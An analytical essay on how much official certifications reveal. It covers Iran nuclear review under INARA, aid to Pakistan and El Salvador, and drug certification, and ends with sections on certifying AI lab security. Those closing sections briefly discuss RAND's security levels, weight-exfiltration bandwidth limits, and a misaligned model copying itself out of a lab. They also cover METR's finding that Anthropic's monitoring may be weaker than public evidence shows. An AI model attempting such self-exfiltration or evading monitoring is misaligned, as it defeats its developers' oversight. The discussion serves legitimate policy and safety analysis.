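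A President can still avoid review by denying that he has made a covered agreement. A witness from the think tank FDD (2023), testifying to a House subcommittee, accused the Biden administration of reaching a secret understanding with Iran and illegally withholding it from Congress. FDD opposed the JCPOA, and its charge is hard to test because outsiders can examine little of an unwritten understanding. The more important case came in 2026, when the text was public.

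The second Trump administration twice negotiated with Iran over its nuclear program, and war interrupted the talks both times. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and American airstrikes followed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), American and Israeli strikes beginning on February 28, 2026 ended the next round of talks and led to fighting across the region until a ceasefire in April. On June 17, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum of understanding.

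*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) sets out the main terms. Iran reaffirmed that it would never procure or develop nuclear weapons and agreed that its enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. The two sides would negotiate everything else within 60 days. The United States promised to issue waivers at once letting Iran sell oil.

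That last promise conflicted with the ban on lifting sanctions during the 30-day review. Senators of both parties had already said that a nuclear deal must go to Congress, as Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) reported. Trump agreed to send the memorandum, but Vice President JD Vance said that officials were "quite confident" they could lift sanctions temporarily without asking Congress, and cited a Justice Department opinion. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, noted the contradiction and said that the department had not published its opinion. The public therefore had to trust the government's reading of the law as well as its facts.

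In the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, former State Department lawyer Orde Kittrie examines what followed. The administration sent Congress the three-page text on June 18, less than a day after Trump signed it. It apparently did not send the verification assessment, the certification or any side documents, although Vance had mentioned "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them written. On June 22, four days into the review period, the Treasury Department licensed sales of Iranian oil, which Kittrie thinks appears to have violated INARA.

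Most of the lawyers who wrote about the memorandum thought that INARA covered it. In Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith argued that Trump lacked the authority to issue the promised waivers. According to Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil*, he also expected any lawsuit to fail because hardly anyone would have legal standing to sue. The hawkish think tank JINSA reached a similar view in *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable* (2026).

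Just Security agreed about the law but wanted Congress to repeal it. It argued that obeying INARA would force the President to delay relief he had promised as part of ending a war, and might end the ceasefire. This objection is serious because Congress designed INARA for a deal about centrifuges and sanctions, in which a month's delay did little harm.

In the administration's favor, the Congressional Research Service suggested before the text became public that a promise to negotiate limits later, an "agreement to agree", might fall outside INARA. Most of the memorandum's nuclear terms are promises of that kind. However, Iran also agreed to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear program during the talks. That is a commitment about present conduct, so the case for exemption looks weak unless the Justice Department has a better argument that it has not disclosed.

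If an agreement falls outside INARA, the administration avoids more than a month's delay. The President does not have to send Congress regular compliance reports, notify it of a major breach, or make the 90-day certification, and Congress loses its fast track for restoring sanctions. If an administration reads the law narrowly enough at the start to exclude the agreement, it never has to decide whether to sign a certification.

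### Where the law stands after the war

The memorandum did not last long enough to test the certification. The review period would have ended in mid-July, and the first certification would have come due by mid-October. But the United States and Iran were exchanging fire again within two weeks of signing, and Legis1, a service that tracks legislation, dates the agreement's collapse to July 7. The period for talks ended on August 17 without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). In November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. Iran's foreign minister said in December that diplomacy remained possible, so INARA could matter again.

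A President who reached a new deal would find the first condition much harder to certify than it was in 2017. Iran has blocked inspectors from its bombed nuclear sites since the war of June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes an IAEA report of November 13, 2026, in which the agency asked for design information about an enrichment facility at Isfahan that it has never visited. The agency also noted regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to nearby tunnels, where Iran is thought to store its highly enriched uranium, and asked to count the material there as soon as possible.

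In 2017 inspectors could answer most of the factual questions, and the argument was about policy. A new agreement would first have to let the inspectors back in. Until they had accounted for the uranium, a President could not truthfully certify that Iran was "verifiably" complying with limits on it, even if Iran had moved none of it and the President considered the deal vital to American security.

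## Penalties, waivers and what a signature tells the reader

President Reagan would have risked losing his main partner in the Afghan war by refusing to certify Pakistan. President Trump risked much less when he refused to certify the Iran deal, because sanctions would return only if Congress voted for them. Anyone who treats a certification as evidence has to allow for what the signer stood to lose by giving the opposite answer.

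### How a penalty changes what a signature is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the allowance. The reader starts with the odds that the condition holds and multiplies them by a ratio:

*odds after* = *odds before* × (chance of this decision if the condition holds ÷ chance of this decision if it fails)

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often presidents sign when a condition fails.

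Suppose that a refusal would trigger a damaging cutoff, and that the condition is 60 percent likely to hold. The signer signs 98 percent of the time when the condition holds and 70 percent of the time when it fails, perhaps by reading it narrowly or resolving every doubt in the country's favor. The likelihood ratio for a signature is 0.98 ÷ 0.70, or 1.4, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.1 and the reader's confidence from 60 percent to only 68 percent. A refusal is far more informative, because its ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.30, or one fifteenth, which lowers the reader's confidence from 60 percent to 9 percent.

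The Pressler amendment gave the President no waiver, so refusing to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device would have cut off aid to an ally during the Soviet war in Afghanistan. A certification signed in those years was therefore weak evidence that Pakistan had no device. President Bush's refusal in 1990 was strong evidence that it had one, because he gave up a relationship he was still trying to save.

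A reader also should not have counted the five signatures as independent evidence. If they had been independent, five likelihood ratios of 1.4 would have raised a probability of 60 percent to 89 percent. But successive signers faced much the same pressure and probably relied on much the same reading of "possess", so a mistake in one year was likely to recur in the next.

Suppose that refusing to certify does the signer little harm and pleases his supporters, and that the reader starts out 90 percent confident that the country is complying. If the signer refuses 99 percent of the time when the country is in breach and 80 percent of the time when it is complying, a refusal lowers the reader's confidence only to 88 percent.

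| Illustrative case | Before the decision | After a signature | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal is costly (Pakistan) | 60% | 68% | 9% |
| A refusal is cheap (Iran) | 90% | 99% | 88% |

The Iran row fits the October 2017 refusal to certify, which was based on the value of the deal and so was almost no evidence about Iran's conduct. By the same reasoning, the April and July 2017 signatures are stronger evidence than the refusal, because the President disliked the deal and would have welcomed proof of a breach. But some of his senior advisers wanted to keep the deal, so the real effect was probably smaller than the table suggests.

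A waiver should make signatures more trustworthy when refusing to sign has serious consequences, because it lets an official admit that a country failed the condition without cutting off its aid. In the Pakistan row, if an official with a waiver signed only 10 percent of the time when the condition failed, instead of 70 percent, a signature would raise the reader's confidence that the condition was met to 94 percent. The record of other certification laws could show whether officials behave this way.

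### El Salvador: certifying progress

In the early 1980s the United States was arming the government of El Salvador against leftist guerrillas, while soldiers, police and right-wing death squads killed large numbers of civilians. Congress provided in the *International Security and Development Cooperation Act of 1981* that military aid would stop unless the President signed a certification every 180 days, starting in January 1982. He had to certify that the Salvadoran government was making "a concerted and significant effort" on human rights, "achieving substantial control" over its armed forces, making continued progress on economic and political reforms, and committed to free elections.

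These conditions required effort and some evidence of improvement, so a President could sign while the killing continued. Thomas Enders, the assistant secretary of state for the region, told Congress that the law "demands progress" rather than an end to abuses.

Reagan signed the first certification on January 28, 1982. The month before, Salvadoran soldiers had massacred hundreds of villagers at El Mozote. In the week of the certification, two American human rights groups published a 287-page report blaming the Salvadoran government for most of the country's roughly 200 political murders a week, according to Time's *As the guerrilla war drags on, a propaganda battle erupts*. Representative Gerry Studds said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *El Salvador Certification* that Reagan had contradicted every account of the country except those of his own administration and the government-controlled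 Salvadoran press.

In 1993 Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked a panel led by a retired ambassador to review how the department had handled human rights in El Salvador. The Secretary of State's Panel on El Salvador found no official who had intentionally lied to Congress, but it found that the denial of a massacre at El Mozote had grown stronger over time. In February 1982 Enders said there was "no evidence to confirm" a massacre. By that summer's certification, the administration was saying there was "no evidence to support" the allegations, which the panel called clearly incorrect. Democrats in Congress and human rights activists accused the department of whitewashing its own performance (Los Angeles Times, 1993). That criticism gives more reason to doubt the panel's favorable conclusions than its unfavorable ones.

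By the fourth certification, in July 1983, officials were franker in their internal papers than in the certification. CIA's *El Salvador* (1983), a secret assessment by several intelligence agencies, judged that progress in controlling the armed forces and prosecuting the killers of six Americans had been "marginal at best". A week later, the *Report on the Situation in El Salvador* (1983), a confidential U.S. government paper on each condition for certification, conceded that success in controlling the armed forces "has not been realized". Secretary of State George Shultz certified anyway. He could argue, on a generous reading of the law, that it required only that the Salvadoran government be "achieving" control.

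The answer also depended on the period chosen for comparison. The US embassy counted political killings of civilians from reports in the Salvadoran press: more than 300 a month around the beginning of 1982, 160 a month in the second half of that year, and 177 a month in the first half of 1983. By this count, killings had fallen by more than 40 percent since the certifications began but had risen by about a tenth since the previous certification. The confidential paper gave both comparisons, while the certification could record only a yes. The intelligence agencies could offer little independent check because they too relied mainly on the embassy's reporting.

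No one had yet refused to certify when Reagan let a bill that would have extended the certifications die unsigned on November 30, 1983. *El Salvador*, a Congressional Research Service brief (Storrs 1983), reports that death squad killings had increased again and that Shultz was quoted as saying the next certification would have been "very difficult" to make. By letting the requirement end, Reagan avoided choosing between signing a doubtful certification and cutting off aid.

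Congress had meanwhile tried a more precise condition. In a spending law that November, it withheld 30 percent of El Salvador's military aid, about $19 million, until the country's authorities brought to trial the men accused of murdering four American churchwomen in 1980. Outsiders could see whether a trial took place, and the penalty was small enough that Salvadoran officers could believe Washington would impose it. A Salvadoran court convicted five national guardsmen the following May. The embassy had been pressing the case for years, so the condition was only part of the reason for the convictions.

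### The drug list and its waiver

Unlike the Pressler amendment, the drug law of the 1990s let the President continue aid to a country that had failed the test, by certifying it on national interest grounds. President Clinton used this option regularly, as the determinations that Chinen lists show. By 2020 President Trump was applying a revised law.

| Year | Countries on the list | Countries that failed | Failed countries with a waiver |
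|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 32 | 9 | 3 |
| 1998 | 30 | 8 | 4 |
| 2020 | 22 | 2 | 2 |

Colombia is the best evidence that a waiver can make officials more candid. In 1997 Clinton refused to certify Colombia at all. In 1998 he restored its eligibility for aid on national interest grounds, without having to claim that it had fully cooperated. Reagan had done something similar in January 1988. He had the power to waive the Solarz penalty, and he formally found that Pakistan wanted American goods for a nuclear bomb.

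Clinton did not use the waiver for Mexico, where he needed it most. Instead, he certified Mexico as fully cooperating in 1997, 1998 and 1999. In 1998 the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration told a House subcommittee that he did not believe Mexico had met its goals or succeeded in cooperating with the United States. Chinen calls the case "particularly telling" because the waiver already gave the president a way to take other American interests into account.

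This is probably because a waiver removes the statutory penalty but still insults the country. Clinton would have had to declare in writing that a neighbor and major trading partner had failed, and explain why he was helping it anyway. Jeffrey Davidow, a senior State Department official, warned Congress in 1997 that overturning Mexico's certification would probably raise Mexican interest rates and slow the country's growth. A national interest certification might have caused some of the same damage.

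Refusing to certify Iran had no such consequence, since the United States gave it no aid. Rensselaer Lee, an expert on the drug trade, told a Senate subcommittee in 1998 that every year the United States refused to certify Iran, despite its vigorous antidrug program, but always certified Mexico. Both decisions were therefore weak evidence of how hard each country was fighting the drug trade.

In April 1998, Clinton said that automatic sanctions put "enormous pressure on whoever is in the executive branch to fudge" the facts. The annual timetable made this worse. According to the Justice Department's *Alternatives for the Imposition of Conditions*, a President who had certified a country could decertify it only by refusing to certify it the following year, even if new evidence of corruption emerged sooner.

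In 2002 Congress reversed the default, so the President no longer has to vouch for countries he doesn't designate as failing. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Certification Requirements and Congressional Modifications in 2001-2002* describes the new procedure. The President lists the main drug-producing and transit countries by September 15 each year, then designates those that have "failed demonstrably" to keep their commitments. He can still waive the penalty for the countries he designates.

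Presidents did not name more failures after the change. In 2020, according to Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "Majors List" of Illicit Drug-Producing and Drug-Transit Countries*, President Trump designated only Bolivia and Venezuela, and he waived the restrictions for aid programs in both. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 1990s, because the countries had changed and "failed demonstrably" is a harder charge to make than a lack of full cooperation. Presidents no longer had to make dubious statements of praise after the reform, but a country's absence from the list of failures now means less than a certification of full cooperation was supposed to mean.

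Colombia failed again in September 2025, when Trump designated it but waived the aid cutoff. The waiver made the finding easier to issue, but Trump was also feuding with Colombia's president and had political reasons to announce it. A waiver can therefore make it easier to state an unwelcome truth or to issue a hostile finding. It helps the reader most when the signer would rather not find fault and the finding itself would do little diplomatic damage.

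### Assurances about American weapons

In February 2024 President Biden set up a similar test on his own authority with a memorandum, NSM-20. It required the Secretary of State to obtain "credible and reliable" written assurances from countries receiving American arms that they would use the weapons in line with international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war (Gluck, 2024). The administration then had to report its judgment of these assurances to Congress, and an adverse judgment could have led it to suspend deliveries.

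The State Department's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024) appeared on May 10, two days after the department's own deadline. It covered seven countries in active conflicts: Colombia, Iraq, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia and Ukraine. All seven passed, although the department acknowledged "serious concerns" about some of them.

The department was more critical of Israel in the details than in its conclusion. Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons* quotes the department's finding that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used American weapons in ways that broke humanitarian law or fell short of best practice in protecting civilians. But the department avoided specific legal determinations and judged Israel's assurances credible and reliable.

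These two judgments do not strictly contradict each other, because one is about conduct and the other is about promises. The 1998 certification on China's nuclear exports relied on the same distinction. Still, past conduct is among the best evidence of whether a promise is reliable, and a reader could fairly expect the department to explain why it did not give that conduct more weight.

The department also tied its judgment to the consequence by assessing the assurances to be credible and reliable "so as to allow" arms deliveries to continue. This may be only a clumsy reference to the standard in the memorandum. But officials will find it hard to judge a promise on its merits when arms deliveries depend on their decision.

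In *Murphy Statement on State Department's Report on Israel's Compliance*, Senator Chris Murphy praised the assessments of Israel's conduct as a "tough, honest look" but said the conclusion disappointed him. CBS News reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, whose proposed amendment had led to the memorandum, was also disappointed. Both belonged to the President's party, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss as partisan.

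The State Department defended the requirement as "a valuable new tool" that it had used to press partners to improve their policies. That may be true, but the department was judging its own success. President Trump revoked the memorandum in February 2025.

### What Congress gains

Scholars and former officials give certifications some credit for informing Congress, though mostly because of the reports and hearings that accompany them. Chinen argues that certifications focus debate on whether a country has met the conditions and how much those conditions should matter. In the early 1980s the administration had to defend its record on El Salvador every six months. But the panel of 1993 found that the process "soon became mechanical". Because of the penalty, State Department witnesses had to argue that an obviously bad situation was improving. They emphasized the positive so much that Congress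 trusted them less, which made their testimony less useful.

The evidence on leverage is mixed. The panel thought the early certifications might have given the United States some useful influence in El Salvador. In July 1983 the intelligence agencies wrote that the new defense minister was supporting moderate policies "in part to satisfy US policy requirements". John Walters, a former drug policy official, told a House committee in 1998 that, to avoid decertification, some countries had taken steps they would hardly have taken otherwise.

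Chinen also cites a study of 116 cases in which economic sanctions were threatened or imposed. The study found that sanctions contributed at least modestly to partly achieving their goal in 34 percent of cases. This figure is only a rough guide to certifications, because many of the sanctions did not depend on a certification.

A threat to withhold a signature works only if the foreign government thinks the President might carry it out. If he will sign whatever happens, the government has no reason to change and the reader learns nothing from the signature. According to the panel, it "quickly became obvious" that the Reagan administration would not cut off El Salvador's aid, and the certification requirement then had little effect on conditions there.

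The Heritage Foundation's *Steady Progress in El Salvador*, which supported continued aid, urged those considering certification to ask only whether Salvadorans would be better off with or without American involvement. That was a sensible policy question, but Congress had not put it in the law. An official who decided on that basis could sign in good conscience without believing that El Salvador had met the law's conditions.

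Congress has its own reason to tolerate weak certifications, since requiring them lets members look tough without voting to end the aid. One congressman who had opposed the policy told the panel that his colleagues "knew that the Administration would certify, no matter what". In June 1983 the House voted 416 to 2 to require progress on the murders of Americans before the next certification, a condition that both supporters and opponents of arming El Salvador could support.

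When Congress wanted to limit the aid, it cut the money. According to Storrs, congressional committees approved only $30 million of a $60 million transfer of military aid to El Salvador in 1983. Congress later provided half of a $50 million request and limited another, for $86.3 million, to $64.8 million. These cuts directly reduced what El Salvador received, which none of the certifications did.

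A President who signs on thin evidence also has little to fear from Congress or the courts. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let one chamber cancel an executive decision. Congress now generally needs a joint resolution to overturn a certification. The President can veto that resolution, and opponents then need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto.

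Twenty-nine members of Congress sued in *Crockett v. Reagan*, arguing that the certifications on El Salvador were indefensible. The judge declined to examine the evidence. He held that their dispute was mainly with their fellow legislators, who had accepted the certifications and could have stopped the aid. That leaves embarrassment as the main deterrent to unsupported certifications, which is weak when the evidence is secret.

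Chinen concludes that certifications control presidents poorly but persist because they help Congress and the president avoid a confrontation. He thinks the greatest harm they do is to make people cynical about the law. At the 1991 hearing on Peru, for example, the chairman of a House subcommittee complained of official statements that "everybody, on all sides, knows are fraudulent".

He recommends that Congress use fewer certifications and make their conditions either very narrow or very broad. A narrow condition might count drug seizures and extraditions, which outsiders can check. A broad one might require only that aid serve the national interest, so that a President could admit a country's failings instead of denying them. But a government can extradite a few more suspects without reducing the flow of drugs, and a statement about the national interest reveals little about what the country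 has done.

Chinen also suggests replacing some certifications with reports on the likely effects of a decision, roughly like environmental impact statements. Without an automatic penalty, officials would have less reason to slant the facts and more room to express doubt. The compliance report already has those advantages, but the 2019 dispute over Iran suggests that officials may slant a report even when no penalty depends on it.

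## What is claimed and checked today about security at AI labs

Before certifying an AI lab as secure, a government would have to define "secure", much as the Reagan administration had to decide what it meant for Pakistan to "possess" a bomb. Researchers have built a graded scale that could serve as the definition. But much of the outside checking that labs and governments have arranged so far covers how AI models behave, not whether someone could steal them.

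### What a certificate would have to cover

A security certificate would have to specify the attacker, because a lab might keep out criminal gangs and still lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service. It would also have to specify what the lab is protecting. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, concentrates on the weights because they combine the results of expensive computing, data and research, and because anyone who steals them can run the model cheaply and without restrictions.

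RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers another kind of lab secret, the methods and know-how behind better models. An employee could give some of these away in a brief conversation. The report proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting them. A certificate that covered only weights could be accurate even if a rival already had the lab's best ideas.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribery, wiretaps, tampering with a supplier's equipment and finding a spare copy on a less secure machine. Strong defenses against one do not make up for weak defenses against another, so an examiner who tested only the lab's network could say little about whether the weights were safe.

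A lab's security claim also depends on the length of time it covers. RAND asked experts how feasible each kind of attack was in a single operation, and warned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Suppose a lab defeats 95 percent of serious attempts, and 20 independent attempts take place over several years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Although the lab would probably defeat any one attempt, it could not honestly claim that its weights would probably stay safe over those years. Real attempts are not independent, because they meet the same defenses, so the figure is only illustrative.

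### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers the lab should be able to stop | Examples of what RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Widely available security tools |
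| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Outside security reviews, few copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Tight limits on access to weights, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

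RAND says a system at SL3 or SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but one at SL5, the highest level, only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. An official who certified a lab at SL5 would therefore be vouching only that the claim was plausible, although readers would probably assume the highest level carries the strongest assurance.

For each security level, RAND gives a definition, which describes the attackers a lab should defeat, and a benchmark, which lists security measures. An inspector can check most of the measures, including whether the lab guards its data centers and how many people can reach the weights, but cannot directly observe whether the best hackers in China would fail. The benchmark is therefore a factual condition, while the definition also requires a judgment about how well the measures would perform. RAND calls the levels a "rough tool" for relating the benchmarks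 to the definitions.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required but disagreed about basics at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A certificate would be most valuable at these levels, where experts know least about whether the listed measures work. Practical experience offers limited help. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

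### What the top level demands

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies. A nonprofit task force has since begun turning the level into detailed requirements for labs to work toward, which do not describe any lab's current security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

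The plan is to develop and train models on a network with no outside connections. The network would hold the weights in "weight enclaves", which could run only approved and digitally signed code. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, even if an intruder had defeated every other defense.

This limit could be very useful, but less so for a model that serves the public, which has to send out much more data. As an illustration, if the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out 10 kilobytes a second, copying all of them takes 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁴ seconds, or more than six years. A public service that produces a million tokens (fragments of words) a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes a second, and at that rate the weights could be copied in about six days. This difference helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some thought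 the limits would hardly affect legitimate use, while others called them both ineffective and harmful.

The draft standard avoids this problem by covering development, training and internal use, but not service to the public. A lab could therefore meet the standard inside its enclaves while running another copy of the same weights in an ordinary data center to serve customers. A certificate that named only the lab and the level would not show that the second copy was outside the standard.

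Two other problems would remain even inside the enclaves. Current commercial AI chips lack some of the security features the draft calls for, and new features take years to develop. The chip makers' security claims also exclude physical attacks on the hardware. In addition, the task force is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out foreign agents without the government's help.

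The draft adapts government rules for rooms that hold highly classified information, but makes the lab's own chief security officer, or a site manager, the accrediting authority instead of a government official. This is practical, because a private lab holding no government secrets has no official to ask, but it means the person approving the site would work for the company that wants it approved.

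### What the labs say about their own level

The public has little information about where the labs fall on RAND's security scale. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives a personal estimate of their level because the information is "not publicly stated anywhere".

Labs make security claims on their own scales. In May 2025 Anthropic announced a security standard called ASL-3 for a new model. The standard was designed to resist most attackers outside governments, but Anthropic excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company. The statement was useful because readers could learn from it which attackers remained a concern. It was also Anthropic's own judgment, and readers could easily confuse ASL-3 with RAND's SL3, which has a different definition.

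Commercial auditors examine AI companies against general standards such as ISO 27001. An auditor who issues that certificate confirms that a company has a working system for managing its security risks, but not that it could stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND's benchmarks include existing standards among many other requirements. At SL4, for example, a lab would have to meet the US government's strictest general standard for cloud services and also test its defenses by trying to steal its own weights.

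In September, ARI, an advocacy group that favors regulating AI, and other organizations complained in a letter to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into whether companies were keeping their own security and safety commitments (ARI 2026). The groups were arguing for mandatory audits, so they had reason to stress how little anyone knew. But even a reader who trusts the labs has to rely mostly on what the labs say about themselves.

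The labs have now promised some outside checking. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29. The accord contained no deadlines, but the companies agreed on dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the end of January, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and to aim for a first compliance review by an independent board committee.

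The labs have not set a date for the auditors to finish. Their published commitments concern "model safety" and do not specify whether an auditor would test a lab's defenses against theft. An announcement that a lab had hired its auditor on time would be true and easy to check, but it would provide no information about the lab's security.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force that oversees the accord. The State Department needs the Director's concurrence for the compliance report. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. His agencies know a great deal about foreign hackers, so he could make an informed judgment about whether those standards were strict enough, but he would also be judging the success of an effort he leads.

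### What the law requires

State and European lawmakers have mostly asked companies to describe their precautions. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. They must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they are carrying it out. But the law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing modest precautions.

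Developers may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The State Department rarely explains its omissions from compliance reports in this much detail.

The California law is weaker on theft. A developer has to report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them quietly, the developer might have no duty under that provision to tell anyone. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

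The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring security as well as disclosure. Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the law calls systemic risk must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law does not define "adequate". Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to state which attackers they intend to stop and to report to the EU's AI Office, which receives more information than the public does.

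Under these three laws, the developer describes its own security, and the authorities can act if the description is false or, in Europe, if the protection is inadequate. None of the laws requires an official to certify that a lab is secure.

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but it is considering three serious proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

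| Bill | Who would examine the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Withhold the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and limit how fast capabilities grow |

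Hashim and colleagues describe no provision under which an official would certify a lab's security, although their comparison is short and one of the bills could contain a narrower security clause that they don't mention. The closest provision they describe is the MONITOR Act's approval for releasing a model. An official who granted it would take responsibility for the release and might consider the developer's security in deciding. But a model could be harmless enough to release and still be easy to steal. A lab could also lose the weights of a more powerful model that it had never asked to release.

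The SAFE AI Act would give officials the best view of a lab's security, because evaluators working inside the company would see much more than outsiders reading its documents. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

### What government testers may publish

The government already examines some models under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026), but the testing measures the models' capabilities, not how well the labs protect them. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for assessing models' cyberattack abilities, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

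Companies can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure protections for these models. The order also states that the program is not a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach, which suggests they doubt that the review is entirely voluntary in practice.

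The administration completed the detailed framework for these reviews but did not publish it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects that only the participating companies would learn the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the testers may disclose, or whether they could announce that a model had failed. The rules for the arms control compliance report, by contrast, are set out in public law.

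### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly read confidential material from Anthropic and published its opinion of the company's own risk assessments. The reviews discussed here concern risks from the models themselves, mainly misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Theft of weights is a different subject, but it overlaps with misalignment. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat.

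METR has developed several ways to tell readers about evidence they cannot see. Its staff read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a later review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public and nonpublic evidence separately. When Anthropic planned changes to another risk report, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

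METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states in the report that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. With a similar sentence in the compliance report, readers would know whether the classified annex could change a finding.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the report as a 186-page document organized around three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", but wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating.

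On October 20 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

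METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. METR did not publish these examples, but it told readers that they led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a law had required Anthropic and METR to say only whether the risk was low, both would have said yes. That would have left out their most important disagreement, which was about why it was low. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it will probably rise as they improve, even if the lab's safeguards stay the same. Without METR's reasons, a reader might expect the risk to stay low and see no need for a new assessment with each stronger model.

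Anthropic still decides what to share with METR and has no legal duty to give it access. A lab with more to hide could decline a review or choose a more lenient reviewer. But Anthropic has shared nonpublic evidence with an outsider that publishes its own conclusions, so readers don't have to rely only on the company's word.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government has already made one formal security judgment about an AI lab, which concerned the lab's reliability as a military supplier rather than the safety of its model weights. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The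 Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designations restricted the use of Claude by the military, and by defense contractors in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

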